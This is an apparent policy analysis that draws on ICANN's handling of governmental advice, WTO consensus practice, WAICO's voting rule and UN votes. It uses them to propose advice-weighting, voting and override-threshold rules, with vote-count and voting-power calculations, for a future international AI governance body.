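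Nine directors voted in favour, three voted against, and four abstained. Two of the four cited possible conflicts of interest, according to eWeek's *ICANN Approves .XXX Domain for Adult Web Content* (2011).

The governments' position had been hard to follow. In GAC's *2011-03-18-ICM-1* (2011), they told the board that there was "no active support" among them for .xxx, that some members neither endorsed nor opposed the domain, and that others were "emphatically opposed". They also warned that some countries might block it, which could make the naming system less stable. The committee's register marks this advice as having met consensus, although the members had in effect agreed only on a description of their disagreement.

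The board took advantage of the committee's vagueness. *How ICANN overruled governments on .xxx* (Murphy, 2011) quotes the board's rationale, which noted that applicants did not need governments' active support and that the committee had advised neither for nor against creating the domain. The board therefore saw nothing to reject on this point. This very literal reading fits poorly with the board's admission in December that it would be acting against some of the advice, but the committee could have prevented this reading by stating what it wanted the board to do. Today's bylaws require every advisory committee to send a clear and unambiguous statement with reasons, which would make it harder for a committee to be vague and for the board to evade its advice.

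The directors explained their votes on the .xxx domain in ICANN's *Transcript of Director Voting Statements for Resolutions 2011.03.18.23* (2011). George Sadowsky voted no, mainly because he doubted that the industry supported the domain and feared that national blocking would fragment the internet. Katim Touray voted no only because of the risk to ICANN's relationship with governments. He said that many governments would be happy to see ICANN gone, and that setting aside their advice would poison a relationship on which its existence depended. Bertrand de la Chapelle shared many of these concerns but voted yes because he thought a refusal would bring lawsuits and, in a few years, a new application for .xxx with fewer restrictions.

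### Would nine votes be enough today?

The .XXX decision got nine votes out of sixteen, or 56 per cent. It would apparently fail under the present rule, but that depends on which board members count towards the total.

The advice rule requires "60% of the Board", which is better read as 60 per cent of the directors at the meeting, though most readers would take it to mean 60 per cent of all sixteen. A general clause near the start of ICANN's bylaws defines a vote of the board as the vote of the directors present, unless the text refers to a share "of all Directors", and the advice rule does not use those words. On this reading, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against rejection, but a director who leaves the room reduces the number of votes needed.

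| Rule applied to the .XXX vote | Directors counted | Votes needed | Would nine be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, as in 2011 | 16 | 9 | Yes |
| Present rule, everyone stays in the room | 16 | 10 | No |
| Present rule, the two directors with possible conflicts leave | 14 | 9 | Yes |
| 2014 proposal, two thirds of those eligible to vote, excluding the same two | 14 | 10 | No |
| 2015 draft, two thirds of the whole board | 16 | 11 | No |

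Under the present rule, the outcome could depend on whether two recused members stayed in the meeting. A drafter can avoid this by stating whether recused members count.

Low attendance makes it easier for the board to reject governments' advice, but a separate clause limits this effect. The board needs a majority of all directors to adopt policies that substantially affect the internet or third parties. If twelve directors attend, eight votes meet the 60 per cent threshold needed to reject advice, but adopting such a policy still takes nine.

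The right to interpret governments' advice can matter more than the percentage of votes needed to reject it. The 2011 board might have avoided the threshold altogether by maintaining that the governments had advised neither for nor against the domain. It could then have argued that there was no advice to reject and that an ordinary majority was enough.

### .AMAZON and .africa: trouble from following advice

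Amazon applied for .amazon, and governments objected on geographic and cultural grounds. The committee advised that the applications should not proceed, and in 2014 the board followed this advice. According to BTW Media, Amazon then took the decision to an independent review panel, which recommended that the board promptly reconsider and judge for itself whether there were sound public policy reasons to refuse. In October 2017 the board responded by asking the committee for more information about those reasons.

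The board then spent another year and a half looking for a settlement between Amazon and the states of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization, but did not find one that satisfied everyone. On 15 May 2019 it concluded that Amazon's proposed commitments were acceptable and let the application proceed, although some governments still objected. In June the committee sent a follow-up request but clarified that it was not new advice.

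The board's mistake was to treat the governments' objection as sufficient reason for its decision, though the panel did not question their right to object. A board that can reject advice is responsible for accepting it, and should be able to explain why the advice was right. That explanation protects the losing party, which has no seat on the committee and may never learn what its members discussed.

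The dispute over .africa raised a similar problem, though the most detailed account comes from one of the parties. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Sophia Bekele, the founder of DotConnectAfrica, writes that ICANN advised the African Union to join the organisation and oppose her company's application through the governmental committee. The company won its independent review in 2015, which she says proved that the board had violated its own bylaws. It then went to court, where a procedural doctrine prevented a trial of the evidence.

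Bekele's allegation about ICANN's advice to the African Union would need confirmation from someone with less at stake. Her broader complaint is easier to accept. Her company won its review and still did not get the domain, and she lists other applicants whose victories changed nothing. A review held years after the board followed questionable advice can establish that the procedure was wrong but may come too late to help the applicant. It is much better for the board to test the advice before acting on it.

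### Auctions: rejected, with a substitute

When several applicants want the same new domain and cannot settle it among themselves, ICANN holds an auction. The richest applicant tends to win, so governments worried that non-commercial groups would lose out. In June 2023 the committee issued consensus advice that ICANN should avoid auctions between commercial and non-commercial applicants, and suggested alternatives such as drawing lots.

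The board put off a decision for a year while it considered related policy recommendations. On 8 June 2024, according to BTW Media, it announced that its plans were or might be inconsistent with the advice, and opened the consultation. It objected that ICANN would have trouble telling commercial applications from non-commercial ones, that drawing lots might be illegal, and that the policy the community had already adopted kept auctions as a last resort.

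The committee asked for an urgent discussion with the whole ICANN community, which led to a new proposal. Applicants could name a replacement domain and switch to it if too many others wanted their first choice. Auctions would settle the remaining cases. The board and the committee both accepted this proposal, and on 26 January 2025 the board formally rejected the original advice and adopted the proposal instead.

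This is the best the procedure has worked so far. Neither side had proposed replacement domains at the start, and involving the wider community kept the board and the governments from making a private bargain at other people's expense. It won't be clear whether the change helps poorer applicants until ICANN has run a round of applications under the new rules. The process took nineteen months for a question that was neither urgent nor dangerous.

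### Does the rule give governments a hidden veto?

Legally, ICANN's governmental committee cannot stop a board decision by itself. Even if the lawyers were right that the committee's advice becomes binding when a vote to reject it fails, at least seven directors on a full board of sixteen would have to decline to vote for rejection. Those directors would hold the blocking power, and the governments would have to persuade them.

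BTW Media argues that rejecting governments' advice is so difficult and risky that the board may avoid it even when it has the votes. The board has to find time for the dispute, assemble a larger coalition, write reasons that will survive an independent review, and negotiate. It also risks losing the goodwill of governments that tolerate a private body running the naming system, some of which can respond with national laws. Staff who foresee this may weaken a proposal before the directors see it. The analysis calls this effect "veto pressure".

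The pressure is real, and Touray gave it as his only reason for voting against .XXX in 2011. But an ordinary majority was then enough to reject governments' advice, and the same rule applied when the board accepted their advice on .AMAZON. Political caution and weak scrutiny explain both cases without the 60 per cent threshold, which adds only one vote on a full board. If governments have a hidden veto at ICANN, it comes mostly from what they can do outside the organisation.

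The number of recorded rejections cannot settle the question, because a board may rarely reject consensus advice for several reasons. The advice may have been good, or staff may have changed the plans early. Directors may have feared a quarrel, or only nine may have supported rejection, which is too few. A recorded rejection can also mislead. The entry for auctions looks like a defeat for governments, but they obtained a change that addressed part of their concern. Labels such as "accepted" and "closed" are just as unreliable. The board may accept an aim but not the proposed method, or close an item because it has replied.

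The four disputes above are a similarly biased sample. They are well known because they became open conflicts, so they reveal little about proposals that were quietly dropped. Studying those would require comparing drafts from before and after the advice arrived, and interviewing the people who changed them.

BTW Media suggests that ICANN keep a public ledger for each item of consensus advice, listing the dates, the board's questions, the number of directors eligible to vote, recusals and abstentions, the exact result, and what changed during the negotiation. Outsiders could then see where a proposal changed and how close the vote was, though not anyone's motives. An AI body could keep such a ledger from its first meeting at very little cost. It would have to leave details of a model's dangerous abilities or a developer's security out of some entries, but it could still publish the dates,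 the votes and the general subject.

### What carries over to an AI body

ICANN's basic structure would work for AI. An AI body could give united advice from governments more weight than divided advice, require its board to answer in writing, and make the board try to reach a compromise while letting it go ahead if that fails. The lesson of .AMAZON applies too. If governments advise the board not to certify an evaluator, the board should ask for their reasons and examine them, even if it then follows their advice.

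ICANN can carry out its decisions itself, through the root zone and its contracts. When the board approved .xxx against governments' wishes, it needed nothing further from them. Governments could block the domain within their own countries, as Saudi Arabia said it would, but they couldn't remove it from the root zone.

An AI body without comparable control over developers would depend on states for enforcement, including states whose advice it had rejected. Suppose governments advise against halting a training run, but the board orders the halt anyway with 60 per cent of its votes. The host state, which may have led the opposition, would have to send inspectors to check that the run had stopped. ICANN's bylaws leave governments free to act on their own responsibilities after the board rejects their advice. If an AI body copied this clause, the host state would have a legal excuse not to enforce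 the halt.

Even people who know ICANN well hesitate to recommend it as a model for AI. Bekele argued in 2026 that its mandate is too narrow and technical, and its remedies too weak, to be a template for governing a technology that affects work, elections and military strategy. She was responding to Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford and former chair of one of ICANN's regional user organisations, whom she took to be defending the comparison. In a comment under CircleID's article, Mok replied that he too thought ICANN could not be a model. He draws a more modest lesson from it, that AI governance should include civil society from the beginning. Neither was writing about the advice rule in particular, and a drafter can borrow that rule without the rest of ICANN.

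The effect of board inaction also depends on what governments advise. In the disputes over .XXX and .AMAZON, the governments that objected wanted to prevent a new domain, so they had what they wanted as long as the board did not act. Advice against certifying a model would work in the same way. But advice to halt a training run is a request for action, and a deadlocked board would give the developer what it wants. Copying ICANN's rule for both kinds of advice would therefore give governments more power to prevent an approval than to stop something already under way. For advice to act, the text should at least require the board to vote by a fixed date and specify whether the advice takes effect if the board fails to reach the threshold for rejecting it.

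Finally, ICANN's disputes were slow. Seven years passed between the application for .xxx and its approval, and five between the refusal of .amazon and the decision to let it proceed. The delays hurt few people besides the applicants. An AI developer, however, can train and release several models in that time, and no board can recall a model's weights, the files needed to run it, once they are published. An AI body that adopts the duty to negotiate should therefore limit negotiations to a fixed number of days and decide in advance whether the developer must wait during them.

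## How governments agree on their advice

An AI body that gives consensus advice special weight, as ICANN does, needs a rule for how its governmental committee adopts advice. That rule determines who can block advice and how much the board can learn from the advice it receives.

### What each rule requires

Suppose forty states sit on the committee. The draft advice is that the board should not certify a new model until outside evaluators have had another thirty days to test it.

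| Rule | What the advice needs | Who can stop it | What the board learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | A yes from all forty members | Any member, even by abstaining or staying away | Every government supports the advice |
| Consensus | No formal objection at the meeting | Any member that attends and objects | No government present disliked the advice enough to object |
| Consensus minus one | At most one formal objection | Any two members | At most one government objected |
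| Silence procedure | No objection before a deadline | Any member that replies in time | Very little, since silence can mean agreement or an unread email |
| Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | No objection or, failing that, two thirds of the votes cast | One member can delay it, more than a third of those voting can stop it | How many governments are for and against |
| Weighted vote | A fixed share of votes, with more votes for some states | Any group with enough votes, possibly one large state | Whether the states with the most votes agree |
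| Double majority | A majority in each of two groups, such as all members and the states that host frontier developers | Half of either group | Whether both groups support the advice |

A delegate who has no instructions from her capital and says nothing blocks the advice under unanimity but lets it through under consensus. The World Trade Organization (WTO) follows the consensus rule and does not count silence at a meeting as an objection. Consensus advice can therefore have less support than it appears to. Ten governments may have doubts about the extra thirty days, for example, but not enough to object publicly.

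Consensus minus one helps when the only objector is the state that hosts the developer. But the host needs just one ally to stop the advice, and two host states could agree to object on each other's behalf. The committee can make this harder by also requiring the host to recuse itself, because the ally's objection would then be the only one and the advice would pass. The founding text has to specify how much weight such advice carries, because it is not strictly consensus advice.

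In a silence procedure, the chair circulates a text and treats every member that does not reply by the deadline as having agreed. This saves a meeting, but Naidu (2026) warns in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* that it treats delegations without the resources to follow a proceeding as having consented. She writes for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, whose members have good reason to worry about this. The problem would be worse in an AI body, where delegates might have to assess a technical evaluation within a few days. A committee that uses the procedure should ask each member to answer "agree", "object" or "no position", and require a minimum number of "agree" replies.

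The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use weighted voting, in which members' quotas affect their voting power. For AI, the weights could reflect population, payments to the budget or computing capacity. Each would favour different states, and computing capacity would give the most votes to the governments whose developers the body is supposed to oversee. Weighting makes more sense for decisions than for advice. If the committee publishes which states supported a text, the board can see whether the countries that would have to enforce it are among them. A double majority provides some of the same information, but it also lets a few host states stop the advice.

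### WAICO's rule

States have already signed an agreement founding WAICO, a new AI organisation in Shanghai. A governmental committee could easily copy the voting rule of WAICO's Council of member states, although the Council makes decisions itself rather than advising a separate board. According to an analysis of the agreement by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, Article 7 requires two thirds of all member states to attend for a meeting to be valid. They first try to reach consensus. If they cannot do so "after every effort has been exhausted", a decision needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting.

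With 29 members, the quorum is 20. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, 14 votes are enough, which is fewer than half the membership. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but 13 is only 65 per cent of 20.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at a bare quorum if all present vote | Votes needed if every member votes | Members that can stop a decision if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
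| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Abstentions further lower the number of votes needed. If 20 of 29 members attend and eight abstain, eight votes carry the decision, little more than a quarter of the membership. Opponents can also block a decision by staying away, because the meeting has no quorum if ten of the 29 are absent.

A committee that copies Article 7 should also require yes votes from a majority of all members. With 29 members, at least 15 governments would then have to support any advice, however many are absent or abstain.

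The phrase "every effort" is the other weak point, because an objector can always say that more talks might help. Magliveras notes that the agreement does not detail the chairperson's powers, and he expects the Council's rules of procedure to do so. The WTO sets no time limit for most decisions either, but it does for waivers, which temporarily release a member from an obligation. If members cannot agree on a waiver within ninety days, they may grant it by a three-quarters majority. An AI committee would need a much shorter period, and the text should make the vote automatic when that period ends.

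The table includes a row for three members because Article 15 lets the agreement enter into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that the quorum would then be two and that one member could pass a decision alone. The second point is right only if the other member present abstains, since two thirds of two votes rounds up to two. He is more persuasive when he says that an organisation of this size would be close to a bilateral arrangement.

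It is unclear whether WAICO has passed this point. It had 29 original signatories, and eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and said that China had been the first to ratify, as reported in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The Russian government has also accepted the agreement, according to the news agency Tatar-inform. No third acceptance is known. The Russian business site Klerk says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but Russia's own decree took effect on the same date, so the site may have confused the two.

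The participants have begun meeting without an answer. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes proposals that Iran made at a first WAICO summit in Beijing. But the difference between signing and ratifying matters for voting, because Article 7 counts member states. If only a few of the 38 signatories have ratified, the quorum is two thirds of those few.

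### Two UN votes under each rule

Two votes at the UN this year show how much the choice of rule can matter. In February, the General Assembly appointed the forty members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

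In November, the Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The draft supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and affirms the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions. The Russian newspaper Kommersant gives 42, but the result is the same under all the rules below. The plenary was due to consider the draft in December.

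| Rule | Panel appointment, 117 to 2 | Russian draft, 79 to 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails |
| Consensus | Fails | Fails |
| Consensus minus one | Fails, with one objection too many | Fails |
| Silence procedure | Fails if either opponent replies in time | Fails if any opponent replies in time |
| Majority of those voting | Passes with 98 per cent | Passes with 58 per cent |
| Two thirds of those voting | Passes (80 votes needed) | Fails (91 votes needed) |
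| Two thirds of all 193 members | Fails (129 votes needed) | Fails (129 votes needed) |

The panel appointment fails the last test because 72 states did not take part in the vote, although almost nobody opposed it. WAICO's quorum of two thirds would require 129 of the UN's members to be present, and only 121 voted or abstained. If the others were absent, the Assembly could not have appointed the panel under that rule. A quorum that works for 29 members may be too high for a body that every country can join, especially if many members have small missions.

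Under a double majority rule, advice would need a majority of all voting states and a majority of the states that host frontier developers. The result would then depend on which states count as hosts. If only the United States and China count, the panel appointment fails, because one of two is not a majority. If one of the American allies that voted in favour also counts, it passes.

These results are only approximate, because governments behave differently under different rules. Paraguay could vote against the panel with few consequences because its vote could not stop anything. Under consensus minus one, the Paraguayan and American votes together would have blocked an appointment that 117 states wanted, and Paraguay might have preferred to abstain. But states also have more reason to object when their objections can block a decision.

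Vote counts alone would mislead a board because they don't show governments' reasons. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, while Ukraine abstained because it objected to one Russian expert among the forty. A board could address Ukraine's objection by replacing that expert, but no change to the membership would satisfy the United States.

The totals from the November vote are even harder to interpret, because many of the 57 governments that voted against the draft did not oppose a UN role in AI. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Norway voted against the draft too, two months after its prime minister had helped to launch the leaders' call for international oversight of frontier AI. Ireland complained on behalf of the EU that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before substantive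 talks there had begun. Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had not been assured of the resources to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

### The WTO's experience with consensus

The WTO has a formal rule much like WAICO's. Under Article IX of its founding agreement, its 166 members decide by consensus and may vote when they cannot reach it. They have hardly ever voted in thirty years. One of the few votes was on Ecuador's accession in the 1990s.

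Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, explains that WTO members avoid voting because they value consensus. Consensus gives small states an equal voice, at least in theory, and governments are unlikely to comply with majority decisions that hurt their vital interests. When the WTO began, people expected members to block a decision only if a vital national interest was at stake.

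The WTO's Appellate Body hears appeals in trade disputes. Members appoint its judges by consensus, so a single objection can block an appointment. In April 2025, Colombia proposed on behalf of 130 members to start filling the vacancies. The United States blocked the proposal, as it had blocked all 85 before it. If each EU country is counted separately, 157 of the 166 members were in favour. Van den Bossche once chaired the Appellate Body and so has a stake in its fate, but the figures show how widely members supported filling the vacancies, even without his commentary.

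The United States also once blocked the agenda of a meeting at which Venezuela planned to request a panel to examine American trade restrictions. India has repeatedly refused to let 126 members add an investment agreement to the WTO's rules, although it would bind only those that joined it. India says members should first settle older issues that matter to developing countries. That complaint is understandable, but in an AI body, a government with a grievance about chip exports could similarly hold up advice on an unrelated model until someone addressed the grievance.

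Members have proposed many reforms this year, and Naidu examines what each would require. Australia would keep the present standard for fundamental decisions. For procedural matters, it would borrow a test from the International Organization for Standardization, under which consensus exists if no important part of the interests concerned sustains its opposition. The EU wants members that block a decision to account for doing so. Switzerland has suggested an understanding that members will not block a decision that neither affects their interests nor requires them to implement anything. Argentina's proposal applies only to adding agreements among some of the members. An objector would have to give written reasons that cite a vital national interest, and would bear the burden of proof.

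All of these require someone to judge whether an objection is good enough. Under the Australian test, for example, someone must decide who counts as "important". In an AI committee, a chair might decide that a country without an AI developer is not important, even if its citizens would suffer from an accident. Australia limits the test to procedure, which reduces this danger, but a simple majority vote would settle procedural questions without any judgement about importance.

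The reformers' larger problem is that any amendment to Article IX takes effect only if every member accepts it. A three-quarters majority can adopt an official interpretation of the text, but may not use this power to undermine the rules on amendment. The states that benefit from the consensus rule can therefore protect it indefinitely. Australia argues that no amendment is necessary, because Article IX already allows a vote. African, Caribbean and Pacific states reply that seventy-five years of practice, going back to the WTO's predecessor, have made consensus the real rule. Naidu does not resolve this dispute.

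WAICO's members could develop the same habit. If they avoid voting in the first few years because it seems unfriendly, an objector will later be able to say that a vote would break with tradition. A governmental committee can guard against this in three ways:

- It can settle procedural questions, such as the agenda and the choice of a chair, by majority vote from its first meeting. Otherwise a host state can keep its developer's model off the agenda, and there will be no advice to argue about.
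- It can hold a vote automatically on a fixed date if members have not reached consensus, so that nobody has to take the hostile step of asking for one.
- It can require two thirds of all members to change its voting rules. This is hard enough to prevent a sudden switch, and it does not give the last holdout control.

The arguments for consensus are also weaker for advice than for trade rules. A WTO decision can change what a member must do at home, while advice changes only what the board has to consider, and a government that loses a vote on it can still put its case to the directors. Compliance is still a concern, since a host state that opposed the advice may refuse to enforce a decision that follows it. But the board needs to know about that opposition before it decides, and it will learn more from the host's recorded reasons than from receiving no advice.

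### Passing on divided advice

Suppose twenty-nine of the forty governments favour the extra thirty days, six oppose them and five abstain. Under a pure consensus rule, the board receives either nothing or a paragraph general enough for all forty to accept. If the committee can vote when consensus fails, the board receives advice supported by 83 per cent of those voting, and the committee has to decide what to send with it.

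A recorded reservation lets a government dissociate itself from one part of the advice while joining the rest. It works best for narrow disagreements. One of the six governments might accept that evaluators need more time but object to a sentence that describes the model as dangerous. The reservation should identify that sentence and give a reason. Argentina made a looser reservation at a Second Committee meeting, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It dissociated itself from every paragraph that did not fit its foreign policy and promised to send the chair a note listing them. Until the note arrived, nobody else could know which paragraphs it meant.

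Governments that reject the main recommendation need a minority statement instead. It should contain their reasons, their evidence and what they want the board to do. If the six think ten days are enough, the board can compare ten with thirty, and may find that the evaluators need fifteen. The majority should not edit the statement, and the committee should send it with the majority's advice and set the same length limit for both.

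China suggested in 2024 that a WTO member that blocks consensus should give clear and convincing reasons, and should keep talking to the other members before and after blocking it. This duty would suit an AI committee well. Because an objection would no longer stop the advice, the board could read the reasons and judge for itself, and nobody would have to rule on whether they are convincing. Some reasons will involve intelligence or a developer's trade secrets, so the committee needs a confidential annex, but it should still publish that a government objected and the general subject of the objection.

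The committee should also give delegations a day or two to correct the record of their votes. The result should stand unless the chair reopens the vote within that time. According to the United Nations voting record for the Second Committee's 2025 session, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia later said they had meant to vote for a text they had not supported. Their mistakes made no difference, since only Argentina and the United States had voted against it, but in a committee of forty, three mistaken votes could decide whether advice passes.

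The founding text then has to set how much weight each kind of advice carries. ICANN has the simplest scheme. Its board must follow the full procedure before rejecting consensus advice, but it only has to answer other advice in writing. In an AI body, that written answer should address the minority's reasons as well as the majority's.

The drawback is that a host state could object to every text about its own developers, and the board would then never have to do more than send the committee a letter. This seems the strongest reason for a middle level. Advice supported by, say, three quarters of those voting and a majority of all members could require the board to meet the committee before deciding. The twenty-nine governments in the example would meet both thresholds. More than three levels would probably be a mistake, because delegates would start to negotiate over which level the advice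 belongs to instead of the AI model it concerns.

### Signs that the procedure is failing

Vague advice is the easiest sign to spot. When delegates need everyone's agreement, they can always get it by removing whatever somebody dislikes. ICANN's board was able to approve .xxx partly because governments had told it only how their opinions differed. The committee can check its draft by asking whether a director could tell, from the text alone, which decision would go against the advice. If two directors would answer differently, the committee should send the text back to the drafters or vote on a clear version, which is more useful to the board than vague text that everyone accepts.

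After a few meetings, the records show which governments habitually object. On 24 November, the Second Committee voted on nine of twelve drafts, and the United States opposed several of them, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). At its next round of approvals, the committee voted on twelve of thirteen. A text on sand and dust storms passed by 179 votes to 3, and the United States explained that it could not support it because it mentioned meetings held in Tehran. The committee's rapporteur had already noted in 2024 that consensus was harder to find than in earlier years, according to a United Nations press release.

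A government that objects often may sincerely believe that the body is exceeding its mandate. The reasons for its objections help show whether it is acting in good faith. If they concern the model or standard under discussion, the committee should try to resolve the objections. If they mostly concern the government's rivals or disputes in other forums, more negotiation over the text will not help, and the committee should vote early.

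The third sign, silence from states without technical staff, is easier to miss because it looks like agreement. Under consensus or a silence procedure, a government that has no one to read an evaluation report is counted as not objecting. If fifteen of forty states never speak, the board may believe it has the support of all forty when only twenty-five have formed a view. To detect this, the committee can count the members that ask questions, propose amendments or reply to circulated texts, and publish the figures each year.

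Some governments, such as Zambia, which abstained in November, would say more if they could afford to. The body should pay for a small pool of technical advisers to work for delegations that have none, and these advisers should take instructions only from those delegations. The secretariat should not provide this help, because it prepares the board's papers, and delegations would be relying on the staff whose work they are supposed to question.

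## Setting the vote a board needs to override advice

The board needs a voting threshold for overriding the governmental committee's advice. ICANN's negotiators settled on 60 per cent by bargaining. The founders of an AI body could choose more deliberately by working out, for each threshold, how many votes an override would need, who could block it, and which mistakes the board would be more likely to make.

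### From a percentage to a number of votes

Suppose a board has n seats and the threshold is a fraction q. An override needs the smallest whole number of votes that is at least q × n, except that a simple majority needs more than half. If that number is m, the blocking minority is n − m + 1.

Take an imaginary board of 20, with five seats each for states, developers, civil society and technical experts.

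| Threshold | Votes needed | Blocking minority | Votes needed from the other 15 if all five state members defend the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 60 per cent | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Two thirds | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Three quarters | 15 | 6 | All 15 |
| 80 per cent | 16 | 5 | Impossible |

Each seat is 5 per cent of this board, so different percentages can require the same number of votes. Two thirds and 70 per cent both require 14. On a board of five, 60 per cent is three votes, the same as a simple majority. It is therefore best to choose a number of votes first and then find a percentage that produces it. Writing only the number into the text would be clearer, but the founders would have to change it whenever they added a seat.

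Small differences in wording can also raise the number of votes needed by one. "At least 60 per cent" of 20 members is 12 votes, and "more than 60 per cent" is 13. Two thirds of 15 members is 10, but rounding the fraction to 67 per cent raises the requirement to 11.

### When states both advise and vote

On the imaginary board, unlike ICANN's, governments can both give advice that raises the threshold and vote against the override. The last column of the table shows the combined effect. If an override needs 60 per cent of the vote, the five state members need four allies to block it. They need two allies at two thirds, one at three quarters and none at 80 per cent.

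One remedy is for state members to sit out votes on their own committee's advice. An override would then need nine of the remaining 15 votes at a 60 per cent threshold, or ten at two thirds. But governments would have no vote on the decisions they care about most, and the board would lose the votes of any state members who disagreed with the committee. It seems better to let state members vote and set the threshold assuming they will vote together. That is a reason not to set it much above 60 per cent for ordinary advice on a board like this one.

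### Absences, abstentions and recusals

Suppose a board's threshold for an override is 60 per cent. Nine members vote in favour and five vote against. Three abstain, two are absent, and one has recused herself and left the room because she works for the developer concerned.

The result again depends on which members count towards the total. The override needs 12 votes whether or not the recused member counts, and 11 if only the 17 members in the room count. It passes only if the total is limited to the 14 members who vote yes or no.

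Recusals matter more when a whole constituency has a conflict of interest. If all five developer members withdraw but still count towards the total, the board needs 12 of the remaining 15 votes to override the advice. If the five state members then vote to keep the advice, only ten votes are left and the board cannot override it. If the recused members do not count, nine votes are enough, and the civil society and expert members can provide them.

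The fairest total for calculating the required share of votes is probably all members who have not recused themselves. Abstaining or being absent then has the same effect as voting against the override, so members should be able to vote remotely. The text should also set a minimum number of votes, such as nine, that applies however many members recuse themselves.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

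The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explain their general method for choosing a threshold in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter available on Econlib. They consider a member who does not yet know which side she will be on in future votes. Any voting rule burdens her in two ways.

The first is the external cost, the harm she can expect from decisions that others make against her interests. It falls as the number of members who must agree rises, and reaches zero under unanimity, because she can then block anything that would hurt her. The second is the cost of reaching a decision, which rises with the number who must agree, most steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs every vote, each member can hold out for large concessions, because its supporters can't replace a member who demands too much, as they could if it needed only some of the votes.

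If requiring k members to agree has an external cost C(k) and a decision cost D(k), the best rule for her is the k that minimizes C(k) + D(k). This means raising the requirement by one vote for as long as each added vote lowers the external cost by more than it raises the decision cost. Buchanan and Tullock explain in Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity* that unanimity would be best if the decision cost were zero. In Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they write that if only the decision cost mattered, the best rule would be to let one person decide.

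In their analysis, a simple majority would be the best rule only by coincidence, unless one of the two costs changed abruptly at the halfway point. They also conclude that a group should set higher thresholds for decisions that could harm a member more. An AI board could therefore set a low threshold for overriding advice on its meeting schedule and a high one for overriding advice on a dangerous model.

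In Buchanan and Tullock's theory, unanimity protects each member from the group because the group cannot act without her consent. But when a board fails to override advice, the advice may take effect and harm her anyway. A drafter applying the theory to overrides therefore has to add a third factor, the harm from bad advice that the board could not reject. This harm grows as the threshold rises.

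A second difficulty is that Buchanan and Tullock's analysis depends on members being unsure which side they will be on. They accept that it has little relevance where people can predict lasting coalitions and one starts with a clear advantage. A government that hosts a frontier developer already knows that much of the advice will concern its own companies, and will bargain over the threshold accordingly. The founders could restore some uncertainty by agreeing on thresholds before they allocate the board's seats.

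### Measuring voting power

Changing a threshold can also shift power between members who cast different numbers of votes, often in ways that are hard to see without a calculation. A voting power index measures how often a member's vote would change the result. To calculate the Banzhaf index, for example, one lists every combination of members that could pass a proposal and counts how often each member is critical, meaning that the combination would fail without that member.

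On a hypothetical board, states cast four votes, developers three, civil society two and experts one. At a 60 per cent threshold, a proposal needs six of the ten votes. Seven combinations have enough: states with developers, states with civil society, any three of the four groups, and all four together. A group is critical to a combination if the others would fall short without it. States are critical in five combinations, developers in three, civil society in three and experts in one. States therefore hold five of the 12 critical positions, which gives them about 42 per cent of the power by this measure.

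| Member | Share of votes | Banzhaf power at 60 per cent (six votes) | Banzhaf power at two thirds (seven votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 40% | 42% | 50% |
| Developers | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Civil society | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Experts | 10% | 8% | 10% |

With a 60 per cent threshold, civil society has as much power with two votes as developers have with three. Raising the threshold by one vote cuts civil society's power from 25 to 10 per cent. It also gives states a veto, because the other three groups have only six votes between them.

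The Shapley-Shubik index counts how often each member casts the deciding vote across the different orders in which members can join a coalition. It gives the same result as Banzhaf's index at 60 per cent, but at two thirds it gives a figure of 58 per cent for the states' power.

Both indices rest on unrealistic assumptions. The Banzhaf index treats every combination of members as equally likely, and the Shapley-Shubik index does the same for every order in which members could join a coalition. Neither accounts for alliances, persuasion or who drafts the proposal. They are useful for spotting a hidden veto in a draft charter but poor at predicting an actual vote.

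When all 20 members have one vote each, both indices give them equal power at any threshold. If each constituency voted as a bloc, however, every threshold in the first table from a simple majority to three quarters would require three of the four constituencies, and 80 per cent would require all four. Choosing three quarters over 60 per cent would then not change any result. Whether members vote individually or in blocs may therefore matter more than the percentage.

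### Which mistake is worse?

A board can override sound advice or obey bad advice. Which of these is worse depends on what the governments advised.

Suppose a developer has applied for certification of a new model. Certifying a dangerous model would cause damage H, and withholding certification from a safe one would cause a loss L from delay. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is p × H from certifying it and (1 − p) × L from withholding certification. The board should therefore withhold certification whenever p is greater than L / (L + H). If the damage would be nine times the loss from delay, this limit is 10 per cent, so the board should certify the model only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that it is safe.

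The board needs to be 90 per cent sure a model is safe before certifying it, whatever governments advise. It therefore needs that much confidence to override advice to withhold certification, but a 10 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify overriding advice to certify.

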